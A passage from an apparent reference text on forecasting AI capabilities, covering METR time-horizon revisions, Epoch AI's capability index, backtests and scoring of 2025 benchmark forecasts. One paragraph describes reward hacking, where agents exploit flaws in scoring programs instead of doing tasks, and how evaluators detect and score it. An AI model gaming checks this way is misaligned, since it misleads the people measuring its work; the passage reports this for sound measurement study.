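| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +0.23 |
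| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +0.15 |

The revision could change which of two forecasts is more accurate. If one forecaster had predicted 150 minutes for GPT-5 and another 200, the first would be closer under version 1.0 and the second under version 1.1, although GPT-5 hadn't changed.

All but one of the new values are inside the old intervals, but this is weaker support for the old values because the two versions have many tasks in common, while the old intervals describe how far an estimate could move with an entirely new set of tasks. METR makes the same point about the doubling times. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity.

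METR's revision lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. This is a 20% reduction, which METR calls 20% more rapid progress, but the growth rate rose by about 26%. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. Over the full period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse the old values for the earliest models.

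METR made a second revision on 3 March 2026, correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 14 hours 30 minutes in late February, and Lee gave it as 12 hours in April. The difference is about a quarter of a doubling, which is small compared with the model's uncertainty interval but would be enough to change which of two close forecasts scores better.

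### The 16-hour ceiling

To find the point where an AI's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the AI usually fails. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, up from 14. The additional tasks cut the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimated times for the others. Within weeks, METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated.

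On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The result for that model is a lower bound of 16 hours.

A lower bound can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. For example, three forecasters with medians of 12, 24 and 100 hours, each with a standard deviation of one doubling, would give probabilities of 34%, 72% and 99.6% to an outcome of at least 16 hours. Their log scores would be 1.08, 0.33 and 0.004, where lower is better. The highest forecast scores best, and a forecast of 1,000 hours would have scored better still. Scoring only the models below the ceiling would also be unfair, because it leaves out the models that improved most.

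The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update may raise the ceiling, though Kinniment and colleagues still say in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks call for judgement. In one, METR's researchers rated AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these leave room for models to improve, but the results also depend on the human judges. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam prefers to measure progress with data on real work inside AI companies, such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) (see *Judging long-range forecasts by their first years*).

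### Different ways of running the same model

When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both to see how much the software matters. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The differences in task scores were statistically significant only for o3 and GPT-4o, so the rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be due to chance. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both, and each model's two horizons differed by at most three minutes. METR concludes that the changes between versions came mainly from the tasks and random variation between runs.

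METR makes some measurement choices separately for each model. It picks a scaffold by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, and later checks whether the token budget, which limits how much text the model can process, was large enough. A forecaster who correctly predicts a new model's capability can still get its published time horizon wrong if the scaffold suits the model badly.

Observed values can also differ because evaluators score cheating differently. An agent may exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. In a made-up example, an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people 10 hours. It succeeds without cheating in 45, cheats in 20 and fails in 35. Its success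 rate is 45% if the cheating runs count as failures, 65% if they count as successes and 56% if they are dropped. The first rate suggests a 50% horizon below 10 hours, and the other two suggest one above. Anyone scoring a forecast needs to know which rule the evaluator used, particularly if the evaluator publishes more than one value.

### The August 2026 audit

Costa wanted to forecast AI milestones from public records, but he decided that the records couldn't support the analysis and audited them instead, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. His sample has 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight (meaning that anyone can download the trained model), and 144 dated events, including releases, test results and corrections.

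Of the 62 systems, 43 have an estimate of their training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. Every open-weight system has a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. Among the closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. An analyst predicting time horizons from compute therefore has seven data points, and they aren't a random sample, because developers choose what to disclose. Costa fits a line to them but doesn't treat it as a stable scaling law.

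He also tested whether values from METR's two versions can go into one trend. For seven models with both values, he fitted

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon).

If the slope b were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Ten doublings on the old scale therefore correspond to about twelve on the new one, and a doubling time of 165 days becomes 137 days. Leaving out one model at a time gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

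Fitting the same line to the seven models in the table above gives 1.26 (calculated for this reference). Costa froze his data after the March correction, which may explain the difference. His method treats the old horizons as exact, and he presents it as a diagnostic, not a full model of the errors. Independent errors in the old values would make the slope look too low, but the two versions share tasks, so their errors are not independent.

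Seven models are also too few to detect a modest change. Costa calculates that a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting that a slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. He made a similar comparison of six systems' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 in log-odds but 1.312 in percentage points, so whether the new test simply shifts the old scores depends on the scale.

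Of the 71 quantitative events in the audit, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's time horizon programme. Costa stresses that these 52 measurements use one set of tasks, so they are not 52 independent checks. The events come from 16 sources, but Costa's sum of their squared shares is 0.542, the same concentration as an even split among 1.85 sources.

METR's share depends on what he chose to count. The 52 events are probably a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of the 26 systems, both taken from the same fitted curve. Counting each system once would lower the share to 26 of 45, or 58%. An error in METR's tasks or human times could still affect all of METR's values at once.

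### The October 2026 study of time horizons

A wrongly shaped curve can also distort the time horizon, and the bootstrap interval doesn't include that error. Nguyen and Fithian tested the shape. Let P be an AI's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. Their baseline, which METR had also tried, is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here α is the AI's ability, and β, the same for every AI, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Model 1 drops this assumption and replaces log₂ t with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), shared by all AIs, which can rise steeply in some places and stay almost flat in others. Model 2 also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, related tasks be harder or easier as a group, and repeated runs have similar results.

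To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method to four groups and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this until every group had served as the test group. Splitting by family prevents a method from being fitted to near-copies of the test tasks. They scored the predictions with the log score, the Brier score and two scores that depend only on the estimated horizons around the 50% and 80% levels. They calculated each score with three different task weightings, making 12 comparisons. On average, both new models scored better than the baseline in all 12.

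Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these AIs are outside METR's 95% intervals. But for most individual AIs, the interval for the difference in scores includes zero, and for the strongest AIs the methods give nearly the same curve. The study therefore matters more for backtests that start in the GPT-4 era than for scoring the latest models. It tests predictions for unseen tasks, not for future AIs.

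Nguyen and Fithian then ask whether time horizons measure what people think they measure. They assume, without testing, that the tasks represent real work, that one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough, and that human time means the same thing from task to task. Many critics dispute those assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian do test whether human time predicts difficulty for an AI, and whether the same multiple of human time always means the same increase in difficulty. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite, but difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a miss of 1.9 doublings in that range (4 minutes against 15) can mean little difference in ability.

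The ability values α from Model 2, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Model 2's own horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may be estimating a general ability more than a time horizon in the strict sense. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and their fits don't use release dates. But they see no reason for the relation between human time and difficulty to stay roughly straight for tasks longer than the current maximum, about 30 hours. If it has another flat stretch there, a small gain in ability could produce a very large jump in the horizon.

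### Why an old model's ECI changes

Epoch AI refits the whole index at once, so a new result for one model can change another's score. Suppose an old model got 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. By the S-curve formula, its capability C is 0.41 above the benchmark's difficulty D. If results from new models raise the estimate of D from 2.0 to 2.3, the old model's capability implied by that benchmark rises from 2.41 to 2.71, even though nobody has retested the model. Its results on other benchmarks limit the effect on its overall score, which is one benefit of requiring each model to have results on at least four.

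The two fixed points of the scale add another source of revision. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150, a model with capability C has the score

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

If a refit widened the gap between the two reference models by 5% before rescaling and left Claude Fable 5 the same distance above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Fable 5's score would drop from 162.5 to 161.0. That 1.5-point drop is larger than the fast line from GPT-5's average miss of 1.1 points. Scores close to 130 would barely change, so this kind of revision mostly affects the newest models, the ones forecasters are trying to predict. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the two reference values. If it changes them, forecasters would need to convert every forecast made in ECI points.

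Estimates of the pace of progress change in the same way. Anthropic had reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before on its own capability index. When METR reviewed the company's internal data in the autumn of 2026, it included unreleased models and estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

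### Scoring against an uncertain outcome

Forecasters can prevent some disputes by agreeing in advance which edition of the data will settle a forecast. For a time horizon, they need to specify the version of the task suite, the success rate, how cheating is counted and the date on which the published value will be read. They also need to decide what happens if the publisher drops that version or gives only a lower bound. An early reading may contain mistakes that the publisher later corrects, as METR did in March 2026, while a late one may reflect changes to the tasks that forecasters could not have known about. Forecasters can choose one edition beforehand as decisive and still score the forecast against both, to see whether the revision changes the result.

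The comparison can also account for the measurement's uncertainty interval. Suppose two people had forecast 200 and 400 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The published estimate of 320 is closer to 400, but the true horizon may not be. On a log scale, the forecast of 400 is closer only if the true horizon is above 283 minutes, the geometric mean of the two forecasts. If the true horizon is normally distributed in doublings around 320, with the standard deviation of 0.54 given above, the probability that it exceeds 283 minutes is about 63%. Both forecasts are inside the 95% interval, so it is fair to conclude that the measurement can't establish which was closer.

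For a forecast given as a distribution, the analyst can add the measurement variance to the forecast variance. Let f be the centre of the forecast, θ the true value and y = θ + ε the published one. If the measurement error ε is independent of the forecast error θ − f, then

Var(y − f) = Var(θ − f) + Var(ε) = σ_f² + σ_m².

In the previous section, Forecaster A gave an 80% interval of 2.5 to 10 hours, which implies a σ_f of 0.78 doublings. With a σ_m of 0.54, the combined standard deviation is √(0.78² + 0.54²) = 0.95 doublings, and the 80% interval for the published value becomes 2.2 to 11.6 hours. An outcome of 11 hours falls outside the original interval but inside the adjusted one. Without the adjustment, only 71% of published values would fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals, even if those intervals were correctly calibrated for true horizons. With measurements as noisy as the one for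 Claude Opus 4.6, the figure would be 58%.

This adjustment is wrong for a forecast that already includes measurement error. Epoch AI bases its ECI interval partly on the scatter of published scores around the trend, and some of that scatter is measurement error, so adding σ_m² would count it twice. The formula also can't correct an error that affects every model at once, such as human times that are all too short. Independent errors average out over many outcomes, but they delay a verdict (see *How much a short window can show*).

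## Backtests that compare several methods on past data

Forecasters can use expanding-window validation to compare methods without waiting a year for outcomes. The forecaster sorts past results by date, fits each method to the earliest ones and scores its predictions of later results. The forecaster then adds the next result to the data used for fitting and repeats the process until the results run out. A method's final score is usually its average over all the rounds.

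### One line tested three ways

This example, calculated for this reference, uses the dated scores in Epoch AI's ECI table from 1 September 2026. It fits a single straight line to the scores of every record-setting model from GPT-4 onwards. Each round scores the line against the records set in the following six months.

| Newest model in the fit | Slope, points a year | Records in the next six months | RMSE, points |
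|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 2.3 | o1-mini, o1 | 10.5 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 5.1 | o1 | 9.5 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o3-pro | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 13.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 | 2.8 |

The table omits eight rounds between its last two rows. The first line is almost flat because the record rose by less than 4 points between March 2023 and June 2024. Then OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The line was 7.4 points too low for o1-mini and 12.9 points too low for o1. Later fits included more reasoning models, so the line became steeper and its errors shrank.

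An in-sample test would not have revealed this problem. It measures how close the line comes to the points the analyst used to fit it, and for the first five models the in-sample RMSE is only 1.0 point.

Random cross-validation could have missed it too. In that test, the analyst hides some results at random, fits the method to the rest and predicts the hidden ones. If the hidden models were o1-mini and o1, the fit would still include 11 models that came out after them. The RMSE for those two would be 1.4 points instead of 10.5, but nobody could have fitted that line in June 2024. Random splits suit questions that aren't about the future. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, hid groups of tasks because they wanted to predict results on unseen tasks.

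A close in-sample fit can also make a poor forecasting curve look good. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Part of the gap arises because METR fits the logarithm of the horizon while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so, as they note, the two curves aren't directly comparable. They tested in-sample because they had so few models, and they say they wanted to locate the curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, more than to forecast.

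Ge and colleagues put the inflection point, where an S-curve is at half its ceiling, at 6 June 2025. METR's horizon estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, so the ceiling should be between 3 and 5 hours (calculated for this reference). METR's revised estimates would raise it to between 4 and 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the preprint, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The interval around that estimate starts at 5 hours, so the measurement doesn't quite rule out the curve, but it makes an early plateau look unlikely. Ge and colleagues themselves call continued exponential growth plausible.

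### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues used expanding windows to compare six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Each starts from either a model's release date or its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Two predict the benchmark score directly with an S-curve. The other four first predict one of two general measures of ability, then use that to predict the score.

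The two measures are the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena and the first principal component (PC-1), the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. When Pimpale and colleagues tested PC-1 on its own, they left out the target benchmark so that the scores being predicted would not be part of the input.

Developers often train a small model on far more data than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. To adjust for this, Pimpale and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that should have produced the same training loss.

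The backtest split 38 models into four groups by release date and ran in three rounds. In the first round, each method was fitted to the oldest group and scored on the next. In the last, it was fitted to the three oldest groups and scored on the newest. The six benchmarks include GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro. The table gives the average RMSE for frontier models, where 0.100 means 10 percentage points on a benchmark.

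| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate route goes from release date through PC-1, followed by the one from release date through Elo. Compute is slightly more accurate than release date on the direct route but less accurate on the others, and the route from compute through Elo is the least accurate of all. That result was hard to predict from in-sample fit, because a straight line from either input to either ability measure had an R² above 0.91 for frontier models, accounting for more than 91% of the variation.

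Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best route for their own forecasts of agent benchmarks in January 2026 (see *Forecasts for the end of 2025 and what happened*), although its error in the backtest was 1.3 percentage points higher than that of the best route. Developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, so the routes in the left-hand column can't be used. PC-1 needs scores on the same set of benchmarks for every model, and some frontier models lack them, but almost all have an Elo rating.

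That difference is too small to be strong evidence that either route is better. Three rounds on six benchmarks give at most 18 separate results for each route, and fewer if a test group had no frontier model. Some of the evaluation windows were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about how the methods perform over longer periods.

A separate comparison helps explain why the release date works for frontier models. Pimpale and colleagues predicted new models' benchmark scores from the true value of one measure at a time, and included all models, not just leading ones. The RMSE was 0.068 for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for the date. The date had the largest error because developers release small and large models at the same time. In September 2024, for instance, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.2 1B came out within days of each other and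 scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-Pro. Restricting the forecast to the best models removes most of that problem.

The leaderboard gives Qwen2.5-72B 1% on a set of hard maths problems, although its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, has 38%. A marking problem seems more likely than a real drop in ability. The test scores only frontier models, which keeps such results out, but they can still distort the S-curve, which Pimpale and colleagues fitted to all models. Their data also list a single Elo rating for each model, so a forecast meant to use only data up to early 2024 may have used ratings that reflect later votes.

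The ranking of methods may not carry over to the forecasts that mattered. The models in the backtest date from March 2023 to September 2024 and include none of OpenAI's reasoning models. The benchmarks mostly test answers to questions, while the forecasts were for agents that fix software or find security flaws over many steps. The backtest is decent evidence that forecasting through a general measure of ability helps over a few months, but weaker evidence that it helps when forecasting agents a year ahead.

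### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 report also used expanding windows, but to test whether AI progress had sped up. If it had, curves that allow for faster growth should predict later results better than a straight line. The table lists the report's eight curves from slowest implied growth to fastest. In the formulas, y is the measure of capability and t is the number of years since the first result.

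| Curve | Formula | Fitted numbers (counted for this reference) |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | y = a₁ + b₁t for non-reasoning models, y = a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models | 4 |
| Piecewise line | a single line, or a line whose slope changes at a date the software picks | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t), c ≥ 0 | 3 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | 3 |
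| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | 4 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | 3 |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

Epoch AI fitted these to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch AI built the mathematical index from individual questions in several maths benchmarks. WeirdML is a benchmark in which models write machine learning code for unusual tasks.

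The first training set for each measure had to include at least four or five results for every curve. That meant starting in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2025 for WeirdML. When there are so few points, a curve with four adjustable numbers can pass very close to all of them and still be far off a few months later. An in-sample comparison would score such a curve well, but the expanding window penalises it because it tests the curve on later results.

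After each fit, Epoch AI calculated the RMSE for the next result alone and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main window in advance. A shorter window would barely test a forecast, while a longer one would leave few rounds with enough later data. Choosing in advance also prevented anyone from picking the window that gave the most interesting winner.

The reasoning split had the best results on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Its second line can start at a higher level and also rise faster, so it can represent both changes that Epoch AI found: a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, and a trend for those models two to three times as steep as for others. A quadratic or an exponential can only bend gradually, so it spreads a sudden jump over the months on either side.

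Several upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so the report doesn't settle on one growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve. The three measures also aren't fully independent, because the maths index includes MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, and Ho and colleagues list these benchmarks among those behind their general capability scale, the forerunner of the ECI.

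On WeirdML, the single line did best. Epoch AI suggests that this could be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, while developers have focused their recent training elsewhere. If so, the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of work developers train for, such as programming and maths problems with answers that a computer can check. But the single line may also have done best because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

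Epoch AI also looked for curves that did nearly as well as the one with the lowest average error over six months. It removed one model at a time from the data, or a continuous block of 10% for versions of the data with a value for every day. Any curve that beat the original lowest-error curve in at least 5% of these altered datasets joined it in the set of "best-performing" curves.

That rule is easy to meet when there are few results. The ECI had about 17 record-setting models at the time, so each model was about 6% of the possible removals. A curve could therefore qualify by overtaking the leader in only one of those removals (calculated for this reference). The rule shows whether the ranking depends on one result, but it can't show whether the same curve would win on a new set of models. Epoch AI calls it "an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test". Formal tests also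 have to allow for the number of methods tried (see *Testing whether one method beat another*).

### September 2024 and the break in trend

In a deliberately unfavourable backtest from September 2024, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the leading models up to then and compared it with the following year's results. The line was slightly too low. Every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model.

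Statisticians call such a change a break in trend. If it happens at time T, a simple way to write it is

y = a + bt before T, and y = a + bt + c + d(t − T) from T onwards.

Here c is the jump at T and d is the change in slope. A forecaster who fits only data from before T can estimate a and b perfectly and still know nothing about c and d. Epoch AI's September 2026 trend lines give an idea of their size. When o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the line for other models (calculated for this reference). It also rose faster, by 14 points a year compared with 6.

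The length of the record before the break also affects the error. The first line in the worked example started with GPT-4 and rose only 2.3 points a year. Adding GPT-3.5 from March 2022, with its score from an earlier edition of the ECI, would have raised the slope to 4.2 points a year and cut the RMSE for o1-mini and o1 from 10.5 points to 9.3 (calculated for this reference). An analyst comparing curves also has to choose where the data start, which can matter as much as the formula.

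Ho and colleagues also tried to detect breaks automatically. Their program fits two line segments, picks the date where the slope changes, and reports an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. In simulated data where the slope did double and the noise was moderate, it usually found the change within two or three months. But it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none, and this false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for investigation.

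On the real data, the program put the break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the original scale. That is a factor of about 1.96, just short of the threshold, so the program would not have reported an acceleration.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a separate analysis of data to December 2025, also dates the break to April 2024. It tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one that gave the closest fit. The slope rose from 8.3 ECI points per year before the break to 15.5 after it. The bent line scored better than a single straight line on both AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalise each extra fitted parameter. This comparison is still in-sample, because the analysis had already used every model to choose the date and both slopes. It also didn't test a smooth exponential, which might have fitted the same data without a break.

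The 90% interval for the date of that break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning models came out. One likely reason is that the two segments have to meet. If scores jumped in September, a bent line can only approximate the jump by starting to rise earlier. So the estimated date is poor evidence that something other than reasoning models caused the change.

### Methods designed after the break

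Expanding windows keep later results out of the fitted numbers, but analysts can still use later knowledge when they choose which methods to test. By April 2026, everyone in the field knew that reasoning models had changed the trend, so a method with a separate line for them was an obvious candidate. A backtest that starts in June 2024, when there were no reasoning models to fit, gives that method credit for a change nobody had yet seen.

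Sorting the models involved hindsight too. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI counts seven named models up to GPT-4.5, and every later model, as reasoning models, which it describes as a simplification. A forecaster at the time would have had to classify each model individually and guess whether the next record would come from a reasoning model.

When Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in February 2025, they knew about o1 and warned that reasoning models might speed up progress beyond those forecasts. They still fitted a single trend, mostly to models that predated reasoning models. A second trend, fitted to the few reasoning models then available, would have been little more than a guess.

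Splitting the ECI data on 17 December 2024, the day o1 came out, would have been a fairly useful guess. A line through o1-mini and o1, the only two record-setting reasoning models by then, rises 23 points a year. Over the next six months, its forecasts would all have been too high, with an RMSE of 4.8 points, while those from the single line in the worked example were all too low, with an RMSE of 6.7 points (both calculated for this reference). The split would therefore have helped even then, but less than a plot of the finished data suggests.

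The two record-setting models released between the April 2026 report and September give a fairer test of the split. For this reference, we refitted three of the curves to record-setting models up to GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026), the latest when the report came out. The scores come from the September edition of the index, so they include some later revisions.

| Curve | GPT-5.5 Pro (scored 161.7) | Claude Fable 5 (scored 162.5) | Average miss, points |
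|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 158.5 | 160.2 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning split | 159.4 | 161.1 | 1.8 |
| Quadratic | 162.5 | 165.3 | 1.8 |

The split again beats the single line, this time on two models that couldn't have influenced its design. But it only ties with the quadratic, which uses no information about reasoning models, and the two err in opposite directions. Epoch AI's published September trend for reasoning models has a smaller average miss than either, at 1.1 points, but Epoch AI included both of those models when it fitted the trend.

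The split may also have done well mainly because it drops older data, rather than because it separates reasoning models from others. Every recent record-setting model counts as a reasoning model, so the split's forecasts now come from a line fitted only to data from September 2024 onward. A line through only the last five record-setting models would adapt in a similar way without any labels. From December 2024 it would have had an RMSE of 4.5 points, slightly better than the split. From March 2026 its average miss would have been 0.8 points, the lowest of any method (calculated for this reference).

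That rule has the same weakness, because the number five was also chosen with the outcomes known. With three models instead of five, the RMSE from December 2024 rises to 6.0 points. No version of the rule could have helped from June 2024, because the data contained only five record-setting models and none of them gave any sign of what came later.

Ge and colleagues use a more elaborate forecasting model, which multiplies an AI model's basic ability by a factor for reasoning and lets each follow its own S-curve. They added the second factor with hindsight, because reasoning had already produced a surge, and their formula doesn't allow for a third source of progress. The inflection point for reasoning falls in June 2026, a year later than that of the single S-curve. They say growth would continue if there were new breakthroughs, so the predicted plateau depends on the assumption that there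 won't be any, which a backtest on past data can't check.

Later information can also enter a backtest through revised scores. In the edition of the ECI used in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5.2 scored 2.0 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out three weeks earlier. In the September 2026 edition, it scores 0.2 points above Gemini 3 Pro. A backtest with the new scores can treat GPT-5.2 as an advance when forecasters at the time would have seen a lower score. To avoid this, an analyst would need to save each edition of the index and fit each round of the backtest to the edition available on the date of that round.

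Analysts can reduce hindsight in the choice of methods by testing rules that someone could have followed at the time, including a rule for deciding when a trend has broken. A fair backtest would also count that rule's false alarms. A forecaster using a detector like the one Ho and colleagues tested would often have switched to a steeper line when nothing had changed. The reasoning split avoids such errors because its designers already knew when the real break had happened.

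## Forecasts for the end of 2025 and what happened

Two forward forecasts covered the same three benchmarks for about the end of 2025. One is the median answer to a public survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The other comes from the statistical model that Pimpale and colleagues chose after their backtest. Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software-repair problems, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. On RE-Bench, the code the AI starts with scores 0 and a human expert's reference solution scores 1, so an AI that beats the reference solution scores above 1.

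### Who made the forecasts and what they knew

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Every question was optional, and 345 to 380 people answered each one about these three benchmarks.

Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. The results therefore reflect the views of a group that already expected rapid progress, not AI researchers in general.

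The respondents made their forecasts on different dates, with lead times of 345 to 396 days, and some knew much more than others. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported far better results on software repair and mathematics than earlier models had achieved. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the project, came 41st overall but 8th among those who answered before the announcement.

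Pimpale and colleagues tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with their own simple scaffold, and METR gave them RE-Bench scores for eight. The newest model was o1, so their data didn't include o3. They made two kinds of forecast, which differ in elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from a model. The "low-elicitation" forecast assumes the simple scaffold, while the "high-elicitation" forecast also uses the best results on public leaderboards. The survey asked for the best score anyone would achieve, so it should be compared with the high-elicitation forecast, but for RE-Bench they made only a low-elicitation forecast.

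### The three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Starting score shown in the survey | Survey median | Model's forecast | Outcome | Survey's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | +7.1 | +6.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% | −20 | −16 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.40 |

The model's forecasts were slightly closer than the survey's on two of the three benchmarks, by one point on SWE-bench Verified (five of 500 problems) and four points on Cybench (less than two of 40 tasks). On RE-Bench, the survey's forecast was almost exactly right, while the model's forecast was for less than a quarter of the actual rise.

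Averaging errors across the benchmarks requires a common scale. One option is to divide each error by the distance between the starting score and the maximum, which forecasters could have known in advance. (For RE-Bench, the survey's background material implies a maximum of about 1.82.) On that scale, the average error is 16% for the survey and 24% for the model. The model was closer than the survey on more of the benchmarks, but RE-Bench alone makes its average error larger.

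Both forecasts were also too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two. It is unsurprising that they missed in the same directions, given how much evidence they shared.

### Why the comparison isn't clean

The RE-Bench forecast from Pimpale and colleagues started from lower scores than the survey did. Their data put the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.51, while the survey gave it 0.61, using the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task. METR hadn't put much effort into elicitation for the scores it shared, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too conservative. Adding the 0.10 difference to their forecast would raise it to 0.83, which is still 0.30 too low, so the lower starting point explains only about a quarter of the error.

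Weak elicitation may also have affected the Cybench forecast. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecast is 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation, a gap of 33 points. For Cybench, the gap is only 11 points, probably because few people had yet tried to get the best performance out of models on that benchmark. If so, the leaderboard scores behind the 66% forecast were lower than what models could already achieve.

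The RE-Bench outcome is also incomplete, because it comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. The survey's forecast was probably still closer than the model's. The model's would have been closer only if the average over all seven tasks were below 0.915. That would require an average below 0.38 on the two missing tasks, well under the 0.61 that the best AI had averaged a year earlier. Epoch AI points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro if tested, in which case both forecasts would have been further off.

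The survey asked about 31 December 2025, while Pimpale and colleagues forecast January 2026. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified rises from 87% in January to 90% around March, so a forecast for 31 December would be one or two percentage points lower. The paper's list of contributions gives 85% for January instead of 87%. Neither difference would change which forecast was closer.

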